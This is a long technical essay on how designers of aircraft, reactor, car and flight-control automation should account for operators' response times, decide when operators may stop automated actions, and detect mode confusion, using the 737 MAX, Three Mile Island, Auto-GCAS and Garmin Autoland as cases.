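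Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check the grade. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But they did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this. In the real aircraft, that reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and bring up alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore showed how pilots respond to a moving stabilizer when nothing else is wrong, but not how long they take to pick out that movement among several other warnings, most of which seem to concern something else.

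Three crews faced the full set of symptoms. In each case the stick shaker started around take-off, before MCAS activated, so the pilots already had a problem to explain when the stabilizer began to move.

The first crew flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the accident. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds and the crew trimmed it back. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then moved two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Switching the motor back on was risky, but it confirmed which equipment was at fault.

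The next crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor disagreement. They also trimmed against the first movement, and about 5 seconds after they finished, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed.

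On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right. MCAS moved the stabilizer for 9 seconds. The captain began to trim against the movement about 3 seconds after MCAS stopped, but only partly undid it. MCAS acted again 5 seconds after he finished. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight recorder data are consistent with the crew having used them.

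Switching off the motor stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer where it was, so the crew still had to pull on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two short nose-up trim inputs, which suggests someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond immediately, but even the one crew of the three that landed went through several cycles of nose-down movement first. Its assumptions can still be defended, because the trim switches worked and that crew used an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA also ordered additions to the flight manual that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout. The Ethiopian crew diagnosed enough to stop the automation with the right switches, but the aircraft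 was still badly out of trim, and they needed more time and effort to correct it.

The three flights also show that an analyst has to specify which action ends the emergency and time that action. The second Lion Air crew trimmed against the movement more than 20 times, which could count as responding, but they had not stopped its cause when the aircraft crashed.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately allowed for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It recommended that manufacturers reassess every case in which they had assumed an immediate and correct response. It also recommended that the FAA develop both tested methods for checking such assumptions and standards for tools that help pilots diagnose failures. The board was working from preliminary accident reports, but NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, told the US Senate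 that Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash had repeated all seven of its recommendations.

### Where four seconds came from

When test pilots introduce a failure in flight, they know what is about to happen and could correct it almost at once, so FAA guidance calls for a delay. According to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the pilot allows at least 1 second to recognise the failure, then another 1 to 3 seconds, depending on the phase of flight, before starting to recover.

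The two longer delays add up to 4 seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of regulators called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how these delays entered the plane's design. Manufacturers seemed to have treated the time that test pilots wait before responding as a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a failure. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so in 4 seconds the stabilizer would move a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

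On the Ethiopian flight, the first stabilizer movement lasted 9 seconds, long enough to move it about 2.4 degrees at that speed. The captain made his first trim input about 12 seconds after the movement started, three times the assumed delay. He may have pulled on the column sooner, but that would not have moved the stabilizer back.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance on recognition and reaction times, and could not tell what it was based on. The 3-second figure came from decades-old guidance, including a 1968 circular. That guidance assumed that pilots constantly watched the autopilot, which they have less reason to do now that autopilots rarely fail. Manufacturers also had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so those who used the standard figure did not have to test it.

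The evidence that did exist suggested that pilots needed longer than the guidance allowed. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. In Casner's experiment, airline pilots also needed substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even for events they expected. In the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues, surprised pilots took about 4 seconds on average just to start responding.

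The delays are still useful in a flight test because they stop a prepared pilot from making a failure look easier than it is. But it is unsafe for a designer to treat them as enough time for nearly every airline crew to understand the problem. In the worked example, 88 per cent of crews needed longer than the 4-second limit, even though the median time was a fairly quick 8 seconds.

### Attempts to replace the assumption

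The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to establish recognition and reaction times from scientific studies that accounted for surprise and working conditions. It also wanted manufacturers to justify a time for each failure, with all its accompanying alerts present, and test pilots to wait the full validated time before recovering.

GAMA largely accepted the criticism but proposed that industry do more of the work. Its working group recommended that manufacturers develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times with representative pilots. Under this proposal, a manufacturer could still start from a standard figure if it then validated that figure for the failure in question.

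Testing each failure is the best of these proposals. The range of response times in the studies that Cardosi and colleagues collected suggests that a short table of official times, though convenient, couldn't cover an unexplained level-off and a collision-avoidance command equally well. However, testing a few crews in a simulator gives little information about the slowest 1 per cent. Even if 20 crews all respond in time, the true failure rate could be well above 1 per cent.

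Congress addressed the issue in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Section 119, which GAMA reproduces, required the FAA to begin within 30 days an expert review of the assumptions behind aircraft design. The experts had to look specifically at how long pilots need to respond to abnormal conditions, including failures that set off several conflicting alerts. The FAA had to report the results to Congress within 30 days of the end of the review.

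The published record does not make clear what the experts concluded. The FAA's public list, *Reports to Congress*, had no report from this review as of June 2026. The FAA may have sent one without listing it, so the review may still have been completed.

The act's strongest requirement depends on the outcome. Before the FAA can issue a new or amended type certificate (the approval of an aircraft design) for a large passenger aircraft, the manufacturer will have to show that it used realistic response times, based on tests or analysis and on scientific consensus. But that duty begins only the day after the FAA issues regulations to carry out the review's recommendations. The FAA has to issue only the regulations it judges necessary for safety, so on a plain reading, the duty would never begin if it judged that none were.

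FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule published on 27 August 2024, standardised the criteria manufacturers use to assess systems on large aircraft, including flight controls. The rule took effect on 26 September, according to a US notice to the World Trade Organization, also titled *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The companion guidance, *FAA Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B*, is dated 30 August. The previous circular allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond appropriately, provided the manufacturers showed that the design kept crew errors to a minimum.

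Part of this reform was overdue. An advisory group had recommended changes to the same safety rule in 2001, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to speed them up.

According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a summary last updated in November 2024, the agency has also expanded its evaluation of what manufacturers assume about people, including how quickly pilots respond. It has published guidance on monitoring and controlling an aircraft's flight path, which it calls an important step towards meeting some of the requirements of section 119. It now includes airline pilots of varying experience in the evaluations that help determine training requirements. These changes should make bad assumptions easier to catch, but they don't provide a tested set of response times, and manufacturers still have to produce their own evidence.

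### When people cannot be fast enough

Nuclear engineers deal with the problem mainly by not relying on operators in the first few minutes of an accident. Safety equipment performs the early actions, and engineers credit operators in the safety analysis, meaning they assume operators will act correctly, only after that. In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives minimum times that a designer should allow before relying on an operator's action. If the plant needs the action sooner, the designer has to automate it or change the plant. Designers in several other countries follow a "30-minute rule", which requires the plant to stay safe for half an hour after an accident begins without any action from the control room.

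These times are deliberately generous, not measured, so the design does not depend on knowing exactly how crews' response times are distributed. They give a crew much more time to stop and think than the 4 seconds assumed for the 737 MAX. Allowing this much time is easier in a reactor, where a large volume of water delays the need to act, than in an aircraft close to the ground.

A grace period of this kind protects a plant if operators are slow to act, but it may not protect the plant if they act wrongly. At Three Mile Island, the operator cut back the emergency cooling less than five minutes into the accident. A safety analysis that assumed no operator action for 30 minutes would have shown the core to be safe, because it would have left out the action that caused the damage. Designers therefore need to consider the actions operators might take during the grace period, as well as those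 they might omit.

In automated cars, by contrast, the driver may have only seconds to take over and may not be watching the road. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver first touches the wheel or pedals, or first steers or brakes. In simulators, drivers often take over within a few seconds when the request is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and about 26 seconds. Times were longer and more varied for drivers who had been reading a magazine than for those who had been monitoring the car.

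Some of the slowest times were probably slow because nothing was urgent, so it would be wrong to assume that a driver facing a crash would also wait 26 seconds. Fast takeovers can lead us to underestimate the time drivers need, because a driver who grabs the wheel within 2 seconds may not yet know why the car made the request or what is in the next lane. For the basic test, the relevant time ends when the driver has done the right thing and the car has had room to respond.

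At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds, which is usually beyond the range of its cameras and radar. A longer warning can help with a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, but the car cannot give much warning of an obstacle it has only just detected. If the slowest drivers cannot respond in time, the car must be able to brake or stop without them.

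## Deciding what the system does alone and when operators may stop it

Designers of an automated emergency system must decide whether it can act without an operator, who can stop it, and how soon. Many cars brake automatically when the driver reacts too slowly, but the driver can cancel the braking by pressing hard on the accelerator. A reactor's control rods also drop automatically, but operators cannot stop them once they begin to fall.

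Research on automation mostly concerns how much the machine does. *What to Automate* (2013) distinguishes the type of automation (which part of a person's thinking it supports) from its level (how control is divided between person and machine). The degree of automation combines the two, and it rises as the machine moves from sensing and analysing to deciding and acting, and as it takes a larger share of the work at each stage.

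### Who starts the action and who can stop it

At the low end of automation, the system only advises. On most airliners, the collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre. False advice does little harm if the operator rejects it, and an operator who carries out the action always knows that it has happened. Involving operators in the decision may also keep them alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. Participants who made the final decision to release the weapon responded faster on a monitoring task than those working with full automation. However, an advisory system can't protect people if the operator is unconscious, too slow or wrong.

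A system can instead announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. This protects an unconscious operator and lets an alert one prevent a false activation. Choosing how long to wait is difficult. In the earlier worked example, more than a third of crews would still be working on the problem when a 10-second window closed, but a longer window delays the action in every real emergency. Silence is also ambiguous, because the operator may agree, may not have understood the announcement, or may have passed out.

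Most of the systems described so far act first and let the operator stop them. Reactor injection works this way, and so did the 737 MAX's trim system, which had cutout switches. The arrangement suits an action that must start within seconds but does little harm if it runs unnecessarily for a while, since the operator can check whether it is needed while it runs. But it also lets a crew stop an action they need, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the injection.

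To prevent that, designers can make an action impossible to stop for a time. IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems, requires a protective action to finish once it has started, and operators must then take deliberate steps to return the equipment to normal. Some Westinghouse plants have a timer that keeps operators from resetting the injection signal for about the first minute, while the equipment starts up. Such a lock makes sense when a half-finished action is worse than a finished one, or when the crew's first explanation is likely to be wrong.

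Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told the trade publication The Air Current that it is generally safer to automate every task in a function, because people and machines then have fewer chances to misunderstand each other. Computers that control fuel flow and power in aircraft engines already work this way. The argument depends on good sensors and on the designers having foreseen the situation. If Boeing had not let pilots switch off the 737 MAX's trim system, the crew that saved their aircraft with the cutout switches could not have done so.

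Designers can also combine these arrangements. A system might let the operator stop it only after the first minute, then restart by itself if the danger returns. Automatic restarts need care, since the automated system on the 737 MAX also restarted by itself.

### The dispute over degree of automation

Bainbridge argued that automation would leave people worse at taking over. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested a version of that claim in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by combining data from 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people's workload fell and routine performance improved. But their situation awareness got worse, and so did their performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. These declines were most likely when automation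 went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues asked 204 students to manage simulated air traffic and prevent conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would conflict and resolved those conflicts. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed six, which the student had to find and resolve alone.

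Students with the higher degree of automation took an average of 12.1 seconds longer than those who only got highlighting to resolve the conflicts the automation had missed. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of those conflicts they resolved. The highlighting group raised more false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely.

The researchers asked students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10. Students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload rose above their own average, and fatigue had a similar effect. In separate analyses of the two groups, the workload effect appeared in both, but the fatigue effect appeared only in the group that got highlighting. Across all the students, higher trust went with catching more of the missed conflicts, although an earlier study by the same research group had linked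 higher trust to slower responses. Trust is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to change how much the automation does.

A 12-second delay would matter little to a reactor crew with half an hour to respond, but a driver with ten seconds would run out of time. The experiment tested only one kind of failure, in which the automation missed conflicts. It never sent an aircraft the wrong way, so the students never had to decide whether to stop it. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they couldn't confirm that the slower students had lost track of the traffic.

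Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results carry over to professional work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they gave expert operators realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of an entire plant. They did not find the trade-off that the lumberjack effect predicts. In an earlier exchange with the automation researcher David Kaber, they had made the stronger claim that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should not expect to deduce how a control room will perform from general findings about levels of automation.

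Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the simulator study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance and had assessed situation awareness badly. The study may also have had too little statistical power to detect the effect. They added that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

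The reply is persuasive on one point, that a small study that finds no effect does not show that the effect is absent. But it contains no evidence from experts. Students who have practised for about an hour have little knowledge of the process to lose, while licensed operators have built up that knowledge over years and work in crews. A designer should treat the lumberjack effect as likely when a lone operator must take over within seconds. For a trained crew with more time, the size of the effect is unknown, and the designer would have to measure it on the actual system.

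Emergency cooling that starts automatically may leave operators less aware of the plant, but waiting for them to start it could destroy the core. So even proof that automation reduces their awareness would not settle whether the system or the operators should act. None of these experiments asked people to decide whether to stop an action already under way.

### When should the operator stop it?

This decision is partly arithmetic. A demand is any occasion on which the system must decide whether to act. Suppose that 1 demand in 1,000 is a real emergency, and that the system acts in 99 per cent of real emergencies and, wrongly, in 1 per cent of harmless situations.

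In 100,000 demands there are 100 real emergencies, and the system acts in 99 of them. It also acts in 999 of the 99,900 harmless situations. Only 99 of its 1,098 activations are real, which is 9 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(real | activation) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

An operator who sees the system act and assumes nothing is wrong will therefore be right ten times out of eleven, but stopping the system can still be a mistake. Suppose letting a needless action run does 1 unit of harm and stopping a needed one does 100. The expected harm is about 9 units (0.09 × 100) if the operator stops the system and about 0.9 (0.91 × 1) if the operator lets it run, so the operator should let it run.

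If stopping a needed action costs *R* times as much as allowing a needless one, the operator should stop the system only when

P(real) < 1 / (1 + R)

With R at 100, that means a probability below about 1 per cent. At the original 9 per cent, stopping is better only if R is below about 10. Several other changes can also reverse the answer, and each row of the table makes only one.

| Assumption changed | Chance the activation is real | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of leaving it on | Better choice |
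|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 9.0 | 0.91 | Leave it on |
| Only 1 demand in 20,000 is real | 0.49% | 0.49 | 1.00 | Stop it |
| The system acts in 15% of harmless situations | 0.66% | 0.66 | 0.99 | Stop it |
| Stopping a needed action costs only 5 times as much | 9.0% | 0.45 | 0.91 | Stop it |
| An independent gauge reads normal | 0.52% | 0.52 | 0.99 | Stop it |

For the last row, suppose that the gauge has its own sensor and reads normal in 95 per cent of false activations but only 5 per cent of real ones. A normal reading is then 19 times as likely when the activation is false, and any ratio above about 10 would reverse the answer here. A gauge fed by the same broken sensor as the automation would not help, because it would match the automation whether or not the emergency was real. A reading that is about equally likely in both cases would not help either, however alarming it is.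 The high pressurizer level at Three Mile Island was one example.

The arithmetic depends on the operator knowing the rates and on those rates applying to this plant in its present condition. A system with a newly failed sensor may act needlessly far more often than it has in the past. The arithmetic also treats a needed action as working if left alone and achieving nothing if stopped. But the operator may be able to restart it within seconds, which would make stopping it much less harmful. A needless action may also do more harm the longer it runs. If it does almost no harm in the first few minutes, the operator can use them to look for better evidence before deciding.

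The system's action can also be dangerous in itself. On the 737 MAX, a needless nose-down movement could destroy the aircraft, while stopping a needed one would have deprived the crew of some help with handling. R was therefore far below 1, and the crew should have stopped the movement even if it was probably justified.

The designer has to decide beforehand what the system does alone and when operators may stop it, because nobody can work this out while alarms are sounding. The designer then has to tell operators which readings would justify stopping the system and make sure that those readings do not depend on the system's sensors. The US regulator's order after Three Mile Island took a similar approach, giving crews specific conditions to meet before they stopped injection.

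### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Designers can also make operators less likely to switch the system off by having it act less often in harmless situations. Fighter pilots, for example, fly fast and low on purpose. A system that pulled up every time the aircraft came close to the ground would spoil their training and could expose them to an enemy, so they would probably switch it off.

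The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. Engineers from the Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, worked to three requirements in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because an F-16 pilot flying near the ground is usually conscious and doing so on purpose.

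The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only when the recovery would barely clear the ground. A pilot who had seen the ground and meant to avoid it would normally have pulled up by then, so waiting gives better evidence that the pilot has lost consciousness, become disoriented or missed the danger. To recover, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it throughout.

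In the earlier example, if a later trigger cut false activations from 1 per cent of harmless situations to 0.01 per cent and detection stayed at 99 per cent, about 91 per cent of activations would be real instead of 9 per cent. Even if detection fell to 90 per cent, 90 per cent of activations would be real. But the system would then miss 10 real emergencies in every 100 instead of 1, and in a fighter, a miss may kill the pilot. The designers accepted some risk of missed emergencies so that pilots would leave the system on.

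In 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn during a training flight over Arizona. The aircraft dived towards the ground until its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up, and the pilot came round. While unconscious, he could not have acted on advice or decided whether to veto the manoeuvre. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. That is strong evidence that the recovery works, but the count does not show how often the system intervened needlessly or too late.

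### Garmin Autoland

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed its Emergency Autoland for flights where nobody on board can fly. According to The Air Current, it was inspired by a 1999 Learjet accident that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The cabin lost pressure, the pilots passed out, and the aircraft flew on for hours before it crashed. Once active, Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reported in October 2026 that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system.

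A passenger or a pilot in distress can start Autoland with a button. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can also be triggered automatically after the system senses erratic flying and steadies the aircraft, or after another Garmin function begins an emergency descent. In both cases, Autoland first checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if it gets no input. A pilot can still stop it after it takes over.

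Garmin has confirmed that Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement reported in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent function and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and nobody was hurt.

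Both pilots were conscious, but the automated radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation". Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* says the operator blamed those messages for early reports that the crew could not fly. The crew had chosen to leave the system on. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), they did so because cloud forced them to fly on instruments, there were mountains below and ice was forming on the aircraft. The operator also said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

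The FAA-approved supplement to the aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. But US rules let a pilot depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the operator relied on that authority. The FAA said it was investigating but does not appear to have published findings by mid-October 2026. Garmin told AIN that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event. The landing is well established, but no official body has publicly judged the crew's decision or explained the loss of pressure.

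The limit on use matters because Garmin's case for the design applies only to flights that have lost their pilots. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that such a flight has little chance of ending well. Regulators therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require of the systems that routinely land airliners in fog, which have two or three of each critical part.

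Suppose, for illustration, that such a system would crash 1 flight in 100. That would be a big improvement for passengers whose only pilot has passed out. But if a healthy crew would crash 1 flight in 10,000 in the same conditions, handing over to the system makes a crash 100 times as likely, unless the crew can catch its mistakes. The King Air's pilots were somewhere between those cases. Based on what is publicly known, leaving Autoland on was defensible. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, and a crew that has just lost cabin pressure can't be sure that its masks are working. If the pilots had cancelled Autoland and then passed out, they would have depended on it to detect that they had stopped responding and start again.

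The claim that the crew could supervise the landing properly is harder to defend. Garmin had expected passengers to be at the controls, and The Air Current reports that Garmin designed the touchscreen to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot's disconnect button. It gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would want. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the King Air's crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Autoland also cannot go around (abandon a landing and climb away), for example when another aircraft is on the runway, and the manual supplement does not mention this. A crew waiting for the system to break off a bad approach would wait until it was too late to do so themselves.

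## Finding the modes that operators will confuse

A pilot who waits for Autoland to abandon a bad approach is relying on a rule the system does not have. A designer can find many such mistakes before anyone operates the equipment by comparing what it does in each mode with what an operator would expect.

Automation surprises are common and usually harmless. *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues) cites a 2017 survey by De Boer and Hurts in which pilots each experienced about three a year, without severe consequences. But in an emergency, operators may not have time to recover from one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the airline accident most often cited for drawing attention to mode confusion is the crash of an Airbus A300 on approach to Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The FAA later said that conflicting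 actions by the crew and the autopilot had contributed to the crash.

### How mode confusion arises

Some automation changes mode without a command. On the Boeing 737-300, if a pilot selects too steep a climb, the autopilot drops the selected climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe. The change of control law on Air France 447 was also automatic. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, note that early automated systems changed mode only when an operator did something, so operators who remembered their own actions knew the mode. On newer aircraft, they also have to watch for changes they did not make.

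One control may also do different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods use the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously selected. Within that band, the selection also put the aircraft into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot maintains speed by descending. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was inside the 200-foot band, so he had no reason to expect a new mode or check for one.

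A display can make two modes look alike. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes the 1992 crash of another A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. The autopilot was in a different descent mode, so it treated their entry as 3,300 feet a minute. Pilots entered both kinds of target through the same display, where the two looked almost identical.

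Finally, an operator may never have learned a rule or may know it and fail to use it. Bredereke and Lankenau note that people under pressure work with a simplified version of what they know and may leave out the part that matters. They may also forget which mode they selected.

These causes often combine. According to Meyer and colleagues, De Boer and Dekker found a common pattern in two leading accounts of automation surprise, in which the automation acts without an immediate command, the operator's mental model has a gap, and the feedback is weak.

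### What pilots knew and what they noticed

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind. The other six were finishing their training for it. Each pilot flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer seated behind them introduced failures. The researchers also asked the pilots what the automation would do next.

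Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but unusual situations were much harder. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft keeps pushing the throttles towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure and could not explain why it mattered.

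Only five pilots expected both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off. Seven did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals, although a pilot might have to do so at once to avoid another aircraft. When the signal that guides the descent failed, its indication disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display.

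Many of these results come from pilots' answers to questions, and a pilot who forgets the autothrottle in conversation might remember it when the levers start to move. But the researchers asked during quiet periods, when recall should have been easier than in an emergency. Some pilots also did not know that their knowledge had gaps, so a survey is a poor way to find those gaps.

Sarter, Randy Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) later recorded where pilots looked. They asked 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly an hour-long simulator scenario with many difficult events for the automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) evidently describes the same experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Changes to the runway, altitude and speed forced them to reselect or recover modes, and on three occasions the experimenters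 falsified the mode display to see whether the pilot would notice.

The pilots looked at basic flight readings much more than at the mode indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a mode indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the experiment as evidence that a person can look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it. Designers should therefore not assume that operators know the current mode just because a panel displays it.

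### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

An analyst needs an exact definition of mode confusion to find it systematically. Bredereke and Lankenau treat the machine and the operator's mental model as two descriptions of the same behaviour. Mode confusion occurs when the machine does something the model rules out or fails to do something the model requires. For example, someone who dials a telephone number expects a ringing tone or a busy tone, and would be surprised if there was no tone or if their own telephone rang.

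They write this in the notation of a formal language for describing processes. A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the process may refuse to perform next. Let *P* be the machine's behaviour as the operator perceives it, and *M* the behaviour that the operator expects to perceive. There is no confusion if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(M)

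where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If either condition fails, there is an automation surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau call it a mode confusion if it still appears when both descriptions include only what matters for safety.

The definition allows the machine's behaviour to be more specific than the operator's model, but not less. An operator who knows that a pump will start within ten seconds, but not exactly when, will not be surprised when it starts. The definition also uses perceived behaviour, so an operator with a correct model can still be confused if they cannot see or hear an event.

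The analysis then goes as follows.

1. List the events that matter for safety, such as gauge signals, button presses, pumps starting and changes on the display.
2. Write the operator's model as a set of states, with the event that leads from each state to the next. It can come from the manual, from training material or from interviews. Bredereke and Lankenau wrote theirs before they described the software, so that the code would not influence it.
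3. Write the machine in the same form, including what the display shows in each state.
4. Start the two in matching states, feed both every possible sequence of events, and record each pair of states they reach.
5. Mark every pair from which the machine and the model behave differently, and trace back to the event that first separated them.
6. Change the display, the logic or the training, and run the comparison again.

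Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also describe the machine and the user's model of it separately, then combine the two descriptions and search the combined states for three kinds of problem. In an error state, the current mode in the user's model differs from the machine's actual mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user's model leaves out. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make. They also propose a way to generate the display and the matching user manual automatically from the description of the machine.

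John Rushby, a computer scientist, used a model checker, software that explores every state a system can reach. He and his colleagues wrote the machine and the operator's mental model as one set of rules, then added conditions that should always hold, such as the two agreeing about the mode. They applied it to an incident involving an MD-88 airliner. The captain had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, but a change to the vertical speed cancelled that instruction without the crew knowing, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Rushby later agreed that it is better to keep the machine and the mental model separate.

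### An emergency pump

This example uses an invented pump that refills a cooling tank. A gauge signals LOW, NORMAL or FULL once a second. The pump starts on LOW and stops on FULL, and NORMAL changes nothing. An operator can also stop the pump by pressing STOP, after which the pump will not start automatically until someone presses RESET. The display shows OFF whenever the pump is not running.

Each cell in the next table gives the machine's mode after the event at the top of the column.

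| Machine's mode | Display | LOW | FULL | STOP pressed | RESET pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | OFF | Running | Standby | Standby | Standby |
| Running | RUNNING | Running | Standby | Blocked | Running |
| Blocked | OFF | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Standby |

The operator has seen the pump start and stop by itself many times but has never learned about the block. They think RESET only clears an old alarm message, so their model has two modes.

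| Operator's model | Expected display | LOW | FULL | STOP pressed | RESET pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | OFF | Running | Off | Off | Off |
| Running | RUNNING | Running | Off | Off | Running |

Now suppose that the tank leaks, the pump brings the level back to normal, and the operator stops it. Later the level falls again.

| Event | Machine | Operator's model | Display | Expected display |
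|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Standby | Off | OFF | OFF |
| LOW | Running | Running | RUNNING | RUNNING |
| NORMAL | Running | Running | RUNNING | RUNNING |
| STOP pressed | Blocked | Off | OFF | OFF |
| LOW | Blocked | Running | OFF | RUNNING |

The model stopped matching the machine when the operator pressed STOP, but the operator can't see the difference until the next event, in the last row, when the pump should start and does not. If the water had still been low when the operator pressed STOP, the operator would have expected a restart within a second and might have noticed that none came. Because the level was normal, the mistake could stay hidden for hours, until the tank needed water again.

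In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, the machine can refuse to start the pump after that last LOW signal, but the operator's model does not allow a refusal, so the second condition in the definition fails. In Degani and Heymann's terms, Blocked paired with Off is an augmenting state, because the operator's model includes an automatic start that the machine will not make. Blocked paired with Running is an error state.

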